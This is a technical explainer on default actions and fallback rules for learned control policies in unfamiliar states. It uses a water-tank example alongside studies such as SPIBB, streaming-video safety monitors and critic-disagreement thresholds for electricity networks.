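# Default actions and fallback rules for learned policies in unfamiliar states

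## Learned policies, coverage and the completed controller

A learned policy is a rule, produced by training, that assigns an action to each state of a machine or process. Engineers train such policies for vehicles, aircraft, robots and industrial plants, either from recorded data or in simulation. A learned policy tends to do well in the kinds of states that were common in training, but a controller on a real machine has to act in other states too. A neural network still outputs an action in those states, because it does so for any numerical input, but its training gives no reason to rely on that action.

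A default action is one fixed action, such as braking or repeating the last command, that the controller takes whenever it does not use the learned policy. A fallback policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and a default action is its simplest form. The completed controller consists of the learned policy, a fallback policy, a coverage test and an override. The coverage test checks at run time whether training prepared the learned policy for the current state. The override replaces a learned action when the action's estimated risk exceeds a set limit, called the safety threshold.

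### A tank, a pump and the basic terms

Suppose a water tank has a capacity of 100 cubic metres. At the start of each hour, a controller turns the pump on or off for that hour. The pump adds 20 to 40 cubic metres an hour when it is on, and the town draws 0 to 20, with every amount in each range equally likely. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The proportions come from the worked example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which has a 100-litre tank with 1 to 2 litres a second flowing in when the valve is open and up to 1 litre a second flowing out.

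The state is the information about the present that is relevant to what happens next. For the tank, it is the water level and whether the pump is already running. More precisely, according to the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the state must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. If the pump had to rest for two hours after each run, the state would also include the time since the last run. A real controller has only measurements of these quantities. In the laboratory tanks of *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023), the sensors return noisy voltages rather than water levels.

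An action is what the controller can do in a state, here "run" or "off". A policy maps states to actions. *Policy function approximations (PFAs)* lists several forms a policy can take, including lookup tables, linear formulas, threshold rules and neural networks. People can write a threshold rule from knowledge of the task, without training, which makes it a hand-built policy. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for learned control, includes one for a simulated water network: open the pump when the tank level is below 5.0 and close it when the level is above 8.0. The example tank has a similar fallback policy. It runs the pump below 30 cubic metres, turns it off above 50, and leaves it as it is in between. This rule is safe from every level. The pump never runs from a level above 50, so the level never climbs past 90 under the rule, and the pump is never off from a level below 30, so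 an hour without pumping leaves at least 10.

The reward is a number that the designer assigns to each step to express what the policy should achieve. In the tank example, the policy receives +1 for every hour that ends with at least 60 cubic metres in the tank, which gives the upper floors of the town good water pressure, and −20 for every hour in which the tank overflows or runs dry. Rewards for real plants are more complicated. The one in *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) combines energy use, a penalty for switching pumps and several bands of tank level.

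An action can pay off now and do harm later, so what matters is the total reward over time. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward one step further off counts γ times as much. The value of a state under a policy π is the expected discounted total from that state onward,

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

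With γ = 0.9, a policy that earned +1 every hour forever would have a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An overflow that was certain to happen in the third hour would subtract 20 × 0.81 = 16.2 from that.

A critic is a learned estimate of value, which cannot be observed directly. It is usually a second neural network trained alongside the policy. A safety critic instead estimates the probability of a future violation, such as an overflow, or the penalty for it. Both critics are learned, so they have the same coverage limits as the policy.

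Suppose engineers train a policy for this tank in a simulator that starts every run between 30 and 70 cubic metres and resets the level to 50 whenever it leaves that band. The policy will have practised only at middle levels.

### Why coverage is always partial

Coverage is the set of states, or of state-action pairs, for which training gave enough evidence to rely on the learned policy. One or two visits to a state are weak evidence. A state's value can be estimated by averaging the returns that followed each visit, but *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that this average settles on the true value only as the visits accumulate. With the tank at 65 cubic metres and the pump running, the stated flows cause an overflow about 3 times in 100. There is a 73 per cent chance that ten visits would include no overflow, and a policy trained on those ten would have learned that running the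 pump there carries no risk.

Coverage depends on the state-action pair as well as the state. A log might hold a thousand hours at 68 cubic metres with the pump off and none with it on, so running the pump at that level is unfamiliar even though the level itself is familiar.

Theorists measure coverage by comparing two sets of visits. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of its visits that policy π makes to the pair of state s and action a, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of that pair in the training data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines the coefficient $C^{\pi}$ as the smallest constant for which

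$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^{\pi} \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

A small coefficient means that the data contain many examples of the states the policy will visit. If the learned policy spends 20 per cent of its time pumping from levels between 60 and 65 cubic metres, and training spent 2 per cent there, the ratio for that region is 10. The training data contain nothing above 70 cubic metres, so the ratio becomes infinite as soon as the deployed policy goes there. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that no method can consistently improve a policy from a fixed dataset alone if the best policy visits states that the dataset never contains.

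Training can visit every state of a tank with two pump settings and a hundred levels, but states nearly always combine several quantities, and the combinations multiply. Adding the hour of the day, a demand forecast in 20 steps and the outdoor temperature in 30 turns the tank's 200 states into 2.88 million. A year of hourly records covers at most 8,760 of them, about 0.3 per cent. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed data, finds that if the data must cover every state-action pair that any policy could reach, the amount of data needed grows with the size of the state space. A neural network reduces this problem by generalising between neighbouring states, but how far it generalises is seldom clear in advance.

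Deployment adds to the problem by changing which states occur. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) distinguishes this change, distribution shift, from partial coverage, since data may be thin in states the deployed policy never reaches. The shift can have outside causes, such as a new housing estate drawing more water or the tank draining while the pump is repaired. The policy can also cause it. An hour of pumping from 62 cubic metres raises the level to 82 on average, and the policy never practised at 82 in the simulator.

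*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) restates a known worst case for policies trained to copy a teacher's recorded decisions, in which the error can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the copy errs with probability ε at each step while it is among the teacher's states, and never returns to those states after its first error. An error at step t then spoils all the remaining steps up to T, and adding up over t gives roughly εT²/2 spoiled steps. For an hourly controller over one week, T is 168, and an error rate of one in a thousand could spoil about 14 hours. If each error affected only its own hour, the figure would be 0.17. Most systems do better than this worst case, and the tank certainly does, but the calculation shows why a low error rate on training states is weak evidence of how a controller will perform once deployed.

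### The completed controller as one rule

Write $\pi_L$ for the learned policy and $\pi_F$ for the fallback policy. Let K be the set of states that pass the coverage test, $\rho(s,a)$ the estimated risk of taking action a in state s, and τ the safety threshold. The completed controller is then

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_L(s) & \text{if } s \in K \text{ and } \rho(s, \pi_L(s)) \le \tau, \\ \pi_F(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

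The controller uses the learned action if the state is covered and the action's estimated risk is at most the threshold. Otherwise, it uses the fallback policy. The test for K might count past visits or measure how much several trained networks disagree. Where coverage depends on the action, the test can examine the state-action pair instead of the state alone. The risk estimate might come from a safety critic or a model of the process.

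For the tank, risk is the probability that it overflows or runs dry within the next hour, and τ is 1 per cent. Looking one hour ahead is enough here only because the fallback policy can take over safely from any level. Many systems need a longer horizon. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version of the tank, an opened valve must stay open for at least three seconds and may let in 6 litres in that time, so their controller must not open it above 93 litres, well before the tank is full.

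Two conditions give four cases. The estimated risks in the table come from a safety critic trained on the same middle levels as the policy.

| Is the state covered? | Estimated risk of the learned action | Action taken | The tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | At or below the threshold | Learned | Level 45, learned action "run", estimate 0% |
| Yes | Above the threshold | Fallback | Level 65, learned action "run", estimate 3.1% |
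| No | At or below the threshold | Fallback | Level 10, learned action "off", estimate 0% |
| No | Above the threshold | Fallback | Level 90, learned action "run", estimate 37.5% |

At 45 cubic metres, the learned policy runs the pump. The controller does not override it, because even the largest inflow with no demand would bring the level only to 85, and such levels came up constantly in training.

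At 65 cubic metres the state is just as familiar, but running the pump is dangerous. The tank overflows if the pump delivers close to 40 and the town draws almost nothing, which happens with a probability of 3.1 per cent. Training still favours running the pump because it earns more reward on average. Running it secures the +1 for pressure and risks the −20, for an average of 1 − 0.031 × 20 ≈ 0.38 over the coming hour. Turning it off earns the +1 only if the town draws 5 cubic metres or less, for an average of 0.25. Under the learned policy, a tank that reached this level once a day would overflow about once a month. The override switches control to the fallback policy for that hour, which turns the pump off, at a small loss of pressure.

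More training at 65 cubic metres would give a more precise estimate of this danger but would not remove it. A coverage test cannot detect it, because the state is familiar. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still take unsafe actions even if they were punished during training, so they keep their override active after training ends.

The level of 10 cubic metres shows the opposite failure. Suppose the pump has just come back after some hours out of service. The learned policy was not trained on levels this low, so it extrapolates, and its output happens to be "off". The safety critic estimates the risk as zero, which matches the simulator runs, where no tank that began an hour at 30 or more ran dry with the pump off for that hour. But the true probability of running dry from 10 is 50 per cent. An estimate of zero would pass any threshold, so only the coverage test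 stops the action, and the fallback policy then runs the pump.

At 90 cubic metres, both tests trigger the fallback policy, and the controller correctly turns the pump off. The risk estimate behind this override is inaccurate, however. The risk of running the pump rose from zero at 60 cubic metres to 12.5 per cent at 70, and a critic that extends this rise in a straight line estimates 37.5 per cent at 90. The true risk is 87.5 per cent, so the estimate is 50 percentage points too low.

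So a low risk estimate is meaningful only in a covered state, and coverage alone does not make an action safe. Other designs also treat risk and coverage separately. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) distinguishes chance variation that remains however much data one collects (aleatoric uncertainty) from ignorance due to too little data about a situation (epistemic uncertainty), and argues that the two need different handling. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) start a humanoid robot's fallback policy when either the predicted failure or the uncertainty exceeds its limit, because predictions tend to be too optimistic outside the training data.

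An engineer could combine the two tests by assigning the highest possible risk to every uncovered state. The controller would then compare one number with one threshold and behave exactly as before. This would simplify the code slightly, but the engineer would still have to find out which states are uncovered. It would also obscure the difference between uncovered states and risky ones, which need different repairs. Collecting data at 10 cubic metres would let the learned policy take over there, whereas at 65 the remedy is a different reward or a different action.

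Papers use the term "fallback policy" differently. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) calls the learned policy the "base policy" and assumes that the fallback policy provably reaches a goal region and stays there. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) uses "fallback policy" for a candidate and "backup policy" for one that guarantees a safe return from a defined set of states. From here on, "fallback policy" means whatever acts when the learned policy does not, with or without a proven guarantee.

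The rule does not check the fallback action. It assumes that the system is in a recoverable state, one from which the fallback policy can still keep it safe. Under the stated flows, every tank level is recoverable. But if the pump fails at 10 cubic metres, the fallback policy cannot keep the tank safe for long at that or any other level. The controller will correctly reject the learned action and then try to run the failed pump.

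## Deciding whether a state is covered

The completed controller uses the learned policy only for states in K, the set that passes the coverage test. Engineers cannot determine K by inspecting a neural network's weights, so they choose a measurable quantity that tends to correlate with reliable behaviour, such as the number of past visits or the distance to the nearest training state, and set a threshold on it.

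Such a test makes two kinds of error. A false alarm switches to the fallback policy in a state where the learned policy would have done well, which reduces performance. A missed alarm leaves the learned policy in control in a state where it fails, and the harm depends on the failure. Moving the threshold usually makes one error rarer and the other more common. If the tank's controller used the learned policy only between 45 and 55 cubic metres, it would miss few failures but would spend most hours under the fallback rule, with poor water pressure. If it used the learned policy from 5 to 95, the pressure would be better but the test would catch few failures.

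### Counting visits

The simplest measure is n(s,a), the number of times the training data contain action a in state s. The pair (s,a) counts as covered if n(s,a) is at least a threshold N.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, built a training method on this count, known as SPIBB. It starts from an existing controller, the baseline, and a fixed dataset that the baseline collected. Training then searches for a better policy under one restriction. For every pair with fewer than N visits, the new policy π must choose the action exactly as often as the baseline $\pi_b$ does:

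$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) \quad \text{if } n(s,a) < N.$$

The rest of the probability in each state goes to the well-visited action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the tank's pump had four settings, and at some level the baseline chose "off" 40 per cent of the time, "low" 30, "medium" 20 and "full" 10. If the data contain too few hours on "medium" and "full" at that level, the new policy keeps those at 20 and 10 per cent. It moves the other 70 per cent to "off" or "low", whichever has the higher estimated value. With only two settings, keeping the baseline's probability for one also fixes the other. If the log never shows the pump running at 68 cubic metres, the policy therefore copies the baseline at that level.

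The baseline is the fallback policy here, but it replaces the learned policy for individual actions rather than whole states. The coverage check happens during training, so the finished policy needs no separate switch to the baseline at run time.

Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with four moves, where each move goes in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time and reaching the far corner earns +1. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. In each of 100,000 runs, they generated a dataset and trained on it. They recorded the mean score across all runs and across the worst 1 per cent. Ordinary training from the data beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that certain state-action pairs appear only once or twice in a long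 log. One lucky outcome then makes such an action look excellent, and the trained policy relies on it. SPIBB prevents this, and its worst runs stayed at or above the baseline, with a slight exception for low N on datasets of ten trajectories.

How much this protection helps depends on the baseline. On randomly generated problems with 50 states and a very good baseline, SPIBB was the only method whose worst 1 per cent of runs remained acceptable. With a poor baseline, ordinary training was safer and did better on average. SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets there, and most of its refusals to depart from the baseline were unnecessary because almost any change would have been an improvement.

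The choice of N has a theoretical answer, which Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, write as a sample size:

$$N = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, ζ is the largest loss relative to the baseline that the engineer will tolerate, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. A problem the size of the grid has 25 states and 4 actions. If the discount factor is 0.95, the maximum value is 1, and the engineer will tolerate a loss of at most 0.1 with a failure probability of 0.05, the fraction is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 25.6, so each state-action pair needs about 33 million visits. A controller that acts once an hour would take about 3,700 years to visit a single pair that often.

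The experiments use values of N between about 5 and 20. With N = 20, the formula bounds the loss at about 128, before a small deduction for the estimated improvement. Values in this problem lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 2. The bound falls below 2 only at about 82,000 visits per pair. The theorem therefore does not justify the values of N used in practice, and the case for N = 10 or 20 rests on the measured results.

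Two parts of the formula make the number so large. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 400 here because small errors in predicting each step accumulate over the roughly 20 steps that matter at this discount. The term $2^{|S|}$ allows for every state leading to every other. Wienhöft and colleagues remove that term by rewriting each transition as a chain of two-way branches, which replaces the logarithm with log(8|S|²|A|²/δ). The grid-sized problem then needs about 18 million visits per pair, and the saving grows with the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues still call such figures infeasible in practice and, like Laroche and colleagues, treat N as a setting to tune. Their bounds help with tuning because they justify a smaller N for the same permitted loss. With their tightest bound, training on the grid needed about half as much data to begin improving on the baseline. A soft variant of SPIBB mixes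 the baseline with the new policy for thinly visited pairs, but Wienhöft and colleagues note that its guarantee depends on an assumption that rarely holds.

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which an engineer can compute for a programmed controller but not for a human operator. In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) found that estimating those probabilities from data made SPIBB's worst results worse. Their method changes an action only at "decision points". An action qualifies if it was taken at least N times in that state in the data and its estimated value is at least that of following the existing policy. If no action qualifies, the method outputs DEFER and leaves the decision to whoever was in charge before.

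The guarantee for this method permits a loss of at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{C(N)}{\delta}},$$

where C(N) is the number of pairs with at least N visits. Pairs that the data barely contain no longer affect the bound. In the grid-sized problem, even if all 100 pairs qualify, a loss of 0.1 requires about 300,000 visits per pair, roughly a hundredth of the SPIBB figure. That is still far above the N = 50 that Sharma and colleagues used on intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. On those records the method deferred to the clinicians more than 95 per cent of the time, and it was the only one of the methods they compared whose estimated value exceeded that of the clinicians' own decisions. The estimate comes from past records, since nobody treated patients with the policy. Sharma and colleagues count the frequent deferral as an advantage, because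 a physician can review a short list of proposed changes. In a plant with no operator on hand, the same test would leave the fallback policy in charge nearly all the time.

Counts also fail in a more basic way. A level of 61.37 cubic metres may never occur twice, so in a continuous state space every count is zero or one. Laroche and colleagues therefore replace the count with a sum over stored pairs that have the same action,

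$$\tilde n(s,a) = \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - d(s, s_i)\bigr),$$

where d is the straight-line distance between states. A stored state at distance 0.2 adds 0.8 to the count, and one further away than 1 adds nothing. They tried this on a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts and datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 steps. Ordinary training did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10 per cent of runs scored as badly as the task allows. With the pseudo-count, the average improved on the baseline from N = 1 upwards and the worst 10 per cent from N = 8.

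### Distance to stored cases and fixed boundaries

A pseudo-count still adds up evidence from many neighbours. A simpler test looks only at the nearest one. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, store a memory of cases, each consisting of a state, the action taken there and an estimate of the state's value. A new state s counts as known if

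$$\min_i \lVert s - s_i \rVert \le \theta,$$

that is, if the nearest stored state $s_i$ lies within a radius θ. The controller then takes the action stored with that case, with small random changes once it starts looking for improvements. Otherwise a hand-built baseline acts.

Their experience with a simulated helicopter shows why the radius is necessary. They first stored every step of 100 flights by the baseline, about 600,000 cases, and always copied the action of the nearest case, however far away it was. The copy kept crashing. They attribute the crashes to small errors that carry the helicopter into regions far from any stored case, where the nearest case's action has little to do with the right one. With the radius test, the baseline acts in those regions and the controller stores what the baseline did, so the known region grows. On a simulated car-parking task, the baseline handled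 every step at first. After 40 to 50 practice runs, the controller used stored cases for practically all steps, and the car hit nothing during this copying phase.

García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states in a run of the baseline, and they warn that a wrong value can cause an unknown state to be treated as known, which can lead to damage. This can happen with the tank. Its level rises by 20 cubic metres on average in an hour with the pump on and falls by 10 with it off. The pump must run about one hour in three under the fallback rule to keep the level in balance, so the level changes by an average of 13.3 cubic metres per hour. The training levels lie between 30 and 70, so setting θ to 13.3 extends the known region to levels between 16.7 and 83.3, which includes a level of 17. If the learned policy leaves the pump off there, as it did at 10, there is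 a 15 per cent chance that the town draws more than 17 cubic metres and the tank runs dry. This way of setting θ suits a system that moves in small steps, such as a car with a control step of half a second, much better than a tank whose level typically moves by 10 to 20 cubic metres between decisions.

Straight-line distance combines quantities measured in different units, so measuring the tank level in litres instead of cubic metres would multiply its weight in the distance by a thousand and make the outdoor temperature irrelevant. García and Fernández consider only tasks where earlier work had used this distance successfully. Zhang points out that distances also become less informative as the number of measured quantities grows, because most points end up at similar distances from each other.

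A fixed boundary avoids stored cases altogether. The engineer specifies a range for each quantity, and the state counts as covered if every quantity lies within its range:

$$K = \{\, s : l_j \le s_j \le u_j \text{ for every quantity } j \,\}.$$

For the tank, this could be a level between 30 and 70. Learned controllers for queues similarly use a limit on queue length. The test takes almost no computation, and an inspector can see in advance exactly when the fallback policy will act. However, a box contains combinations that never occurred in the training data. If the data contain low levels only in summer and freezing temperatures only with a full tank, then a low level on a freezing night lies inside both ranges even though the data contain no such case. A nearest-case test with sensible scaling would detect that combination.

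### Novelty detection and disagreement between networks

Novelty detection fits a region of any shape around the training data. One standard tool, the one-class support vector machine, learns a function that returns +1 inside a small region containing most of the training points and −1 elsewhere. Because the region's shape adapts to the data, the empty corner with the low level and the freezing night can fall outside it. The method can still only use the numbers it receives. If a pipe starts to leak while the tank stands at 50 cubic metres, a detector that receives only the present level and pump setting will raise no alarm, because that level is familiar. A detector that receives the last several levels could detect that they are falling too fast.

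Another approach compares the outputs of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The outputs should be similar where data are plentiful, but they tend to diverge where data are missing because they depend on the starting weights there. A possible advantage over novelty detection is that this test need not raise an alarm in every unfamiliar state, since the learned policy may perform well in some of them.

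Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) compared the two approaches at run time in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the study as the first, to their knowledge, to explore uncertainty signals for safe sequential decisions. García and Fernández had already used a distance test to decide when to switch to a baseline, mainly as protection during training. Rotman and colleagues monitor a trained policy and switch away from it when conditions no longer resemble its training conditions.

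Their task was video streaming. A player downloads a video in pieces of about four seconds and chooses a picture quality for each. If it chooses too high a quality for the connection, playback stalls. The score rewards quality and subtracts penalties for stalls and for abrupt changes. The learned policy was Pensieve, a neural network from earlier work. The fallback policy was Buffer-Based, a simple hand-built rule that performs well on many kinds of network. Rotman and colleagues tried three signals for switching from Pensieve to the rule:

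| Signal | Input | Measure | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detection | Mean and spread of recent download speeds | One-class support vector machine, output +1 or −1 | Under 8 seconds |
| Policy disagreement | Action probabilities from five separately trained policies | Sum of their divergences from the average probabilities | About 8 hours per policy |
| Value disagreement | Value estimates from five critics of one policy | Sum of their distances from the average estimate | About 4 hours per critic |

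Both measures of disagreement excluded the two most extreme of the five outputs. The player switched to the fallback when the variance of the measure over the last five steps exceeded a threshold several times in a row. The novelty detector had to output −1 three times in a row before the player switched, which took about twelve seconds of video. These delays prevent a single odd measurement from triggering a false alarm, but they leave the learned policy in control a little longer when the alarm is real.

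Rotman and colleagues used six collections of network conditions: mobile data recorded in Norway, mobile data recorded in Belgium, and four artificial distributions. When training and test conditions came from the same collection, Pensieve beat the Buffer-Based rule in all six cases, and the three protected versions scored between Pensieve and the rule. The protected versions had identical scores because the researchers had tuned the disagreement thresholds to match the novelty detector's performance under familiar conditions. False alarms account for the gap between the protected versions and plain Pensieve.

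Training on one collection and testing on another gives 30 mismatched pairs. On these, Pensieve usually did worse than the Buffer-Based rule, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. All three signals raised its lowest, mean and median scores, but their results differed greatly. Novelty detection had the highest mean and the highest minimum score. Value disagreement reached the highest single score because it sometimes kept Pensieve running in unfamiliar conditions that Pensieve could handle. Policy disagreement worked in a typical mismatch, with a slightly higher median than the others, but it failed so badly in some that its mean was below that of random choice.

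Rotman and colleagues suggest that this happens because two good policies can choose different actions, so separately trained policies disagree even under familiar conditions. The threshold must then be high to avoid constant false alarms, and a high threshold misses real changes. The five critics, by contrast, all estimate the value of the same policy, so in familiar conditions they have the same correct answer to converge on. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture and tested only one learned policy on one task.

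Disagreement between critics can also miss errors, as the tank example shows. At 10 cubic metres with the pump off, the safety critic wrongly estimated the risk as zero, and four more critics trained on the same runs would probably do the same. Their disagreement would then be zero, so no threshold on it would catch the error. A boundary at 30 cubic metres would. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence in a region where the data are one-sided.

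### Setting the threshold from harmful states

Rotman and colleagues set their thresholds by performance under familiar conditions, which controls false alarms. If an engineer places the threshold above 95 per cent of the scores from familiar states, about 5 per cent of such states will trigger the fallback policy, but the rate of missed alarms remains unknown. The alternative is to collect states in which the learned policy does badly and place the threshold below most of their scores, which controls missed alarms but not false alarms.

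Zhang's paper on electricity distribution networks uses the second approach. The learned policy, a neural network, sets generators, batteries, capacitors and transformer taps. The fallback is an optimisation program that uses a model of the electricity network to compute a feasible dispatch for the current hour. It is slower than the learned policy but directly enforces the modelled voltage and current limits.

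The uncertainty score comes from several critics that each predict a whole distribution of future returns instead of a single average. Zhang also runs each critic several times with random parts of the network switched off, which produces further predictions. The epistemic score of a state-action pair is the average squared distance of these distributions from their common centre,

$$D(s,a) = \frac{W_2(P_1, \bar P)^2 + \dots + W_2(P_n, \bar P)^2}{n},$$

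where $P_1, \dots, P_n$ are the predicted distributions, $\bar P$ is their centre, and $W_2$ measures distance by comparing the distributions quantile by quantile. The aleatoric score is the average variance within the distributions. Two small cases show the difference. If two critics both predict a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, the aleatoric score is 25 and the epistemic score is 0, because the critics agree that the outcome is a coin toss. If one critic predicts exactly 0 and the other exactly 10, the aleatoric score is 0 and the epistemic score is 25. Only the epistemic score triggers the fallback policy.

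To set the threshold, Zhang takes states held out from training and compares the learned policy with a reference policy fitted to the held-out conditions. A state is critical if the learned policy earns much less reward from there than the reference policy, or breaks the network's limits by much more. The threshold is then a low quantile of the critical states' scores:

$$u^\ast = \widehat{Q}_{\epsilon_{\text{miss}}}\bigl(\{D(s, \pi_L(s)) : s \text{ critical}\}\bigr).$$

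With 200 critical states and a miss tolerance $\epsilon_{\text{miss}}$ of 10 per cent, the threshold is about the 20th lowest score, so about 180 of those states score above it. At run time, the fallback policy acts whenever the learned action's score reaches the threshold. Zhang calibrates each trained model separately because raw scores are not comparable across models.

The main tests simulated a low-voltage network with 907 connection points and 286 control quantities. With a miss tolerance of 10 per cent, the fallback policy ran in 75.8 per cent of the held-out episodes. It removed 94.0 per cent of the excess constraint cost in critical states and 90.7 per cent of the lost reward. Excess constraint cost measures how much further the learned policy broke voltage and loading limits than the reference policy did. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, the fallback policy ran in 61.5 per cent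 of episodes and removed 88.0 per cent of the excess constraint cost.

The stricter setting therefore calls the optimiser in another 14 episodes out of 100 to remove another 6 per cent of the excess cost. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how expensive the optimiser is to run and how serious a voltage violation is. Under either setting, the learned policy keeps sole control in fewer than half the episodes, so training it brings only a modest benefit. These percentages come from held-out episodes in simulation, and a network whose days are mostly ordinary would presumably need the fallback policy less often.

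Zhang also compared the score with simpler detectors. The second column of the table below gives the probability that a random unfamiliar episode scores higher than a random familiar one. The third gives the share of familiar episodes that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The last two give the rank correlation between the score and the damage done, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no correlation.

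| Score | Unfamiliar above familiar | False alarms at 95% detection | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with excess constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic disagreement (5 to 11 critics) | 0.971–0.986 | 5.8–7.8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | 5.9% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.4% | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

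A nearest-neighbour detector distinguishes unfamiliar episodes from familiar ones about as well as the elaborate score, and it raises fewer false alarms than an ensemble of five critics. With one episode a day, a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent would trigger the fallback policy on about 22 ordinary days a year.

The detectors differ mainly in the last two columns. The simple detectors measure how unusual a state is, which in these tests had little to do with how badly the learned policy performed there. A sunny day with very low demand can be very unusual but harmless. Critic disagreement measures how much the critics' predictions of the consequences differ, so it tracks harm more closely, although with a correlation of 0.46 many harmful episodes still get middling scores. The estimates also varied a lot between trained models, especially for the simple detectors. A simple detector is enough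 for an engineer who only wants to know whether conditions have changed, but critics are worth the extra resources if the fallback policy is too slow or performs too poorly to use on every unusual day.

### Unfamiliar states outside the calibration set

With a miss tolerance of 10 per cent, the test should catch roughly 90 per cent of dangerous states of the same kinds as those in the calibration set, but there is no such assurance for other kinds. If an engineer has 50 critical states and sets the threshold at the fifth lowest score, the true miss rate for new states of the same kinds could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 19 per cent. More calibration states narrow this range.

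Adding more critical states does not help with a different kind of state. Zhang drew the critical states from invented surges in demand, failures of solar power, price spikes, steep evening ramps and combinations of these. Keeping the calibration episodes separate from the test episodes guards against tuning the threshold to the test, but it does not show how the threshold would behave in a disturbance outside that set. Zhang's other experiments suggest that the score depends heavily on the kind of disturbance. It rose only mildly for small distortions of the load and solar curves, and much more for heavy sensor noise or demand data from another city. When simulated attackers falsified the sensor readings, the score generally rose as the attack went on, but when the attackers had no access to the model, it rose only at some hours.

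The calibrated figure can be far from the truth, as the tank example shows. Suppose the tank's engineers calibrate a disagreement score on simulated surges in demand, where the critics' estimates spread widely, and the test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous states. Then a pipe begins to leak 15 cubic metres an hour. The level is 50 and the pump is off, both among the most common readings in the training data. The critics receive only those readings, so they give their usual estimates and agree closely. The test could miss every dangerous hour that the leak causes while its measured miss rate remains 10 per cent.

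The other tests have the same problem, as their thresholds also come from conditions that somebody has recorded or imagined. During the leak, the visit count for 50 cubic metres stays high, the nearest stored case is still close, and the level is well within any boundary. Once the engineers have thought of leaks, they can simulate some, add the recent rate of change to the state and recalibrate. The miss rate they measure will then apply to leaks like the ones they simulated.

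## Choosing the default action or fallback policy

The coverage test only determines whether the learned policy should act, so when it shouldn't, something else must choose the action. This was easy for the tank because its hand-built rule is safe from any starting level, but most machines have no rule that good. Engineers choose between a fixed action, a hand-built controller, a second learned policy trained to recover, and a call to a person. If they choose none of these, the machine will still have a default, but nobody will have chosen it deliberately.

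### The default when nobody chooses one

With a lookup table, the accidental default depends on programming details. If the table stores only the states visited in training, looking up any other state finds no entry, and the program either stops with an error or continues with the surrounding code, which might leave the last command in force. If the table has an entry for every state, the entries for unvisited states keep their initial values, usually zero for every action. The code that picks the highest-valued action usually breaks such ties by taking the first action listed. A tank controller would therefore turn the pump off at 10 cubic metres if its programmer had listed "off" before "run", and run it at 95 if the order were reversed.

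States where training covered only some of the actions can be worse. If the rewards are mostly penalties, every tried action has a negative value, while an untried action keeps its initial value of zero. The controller then selects the untried action because its value is higher.

A neural network extrapolates instead. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) analyses networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Outside the training data, their outputs soon follow straight lines, often starting near the edge of the data. With suitable training data, these networks can therefore extrapolate linear relationships correctly, but not most nonlinear ones. The tank's safety critic made this kind of error at 90 cubic metres, where it estimated a risk of 37.5 per cent instead of 87.5 per cent.

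For inputs with many dimensions, such as images, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern. As inputs became less familiar, the outputs drifted towards a constant, which was often close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input at all:

$$c^\ast = \arg\min_{c}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(c, y_i).$$

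Here the $y_i$ are the correct answers in the training data and ℓ is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The constant is the average training answer for squared error, and the frequency of each class for the usual classification loss.

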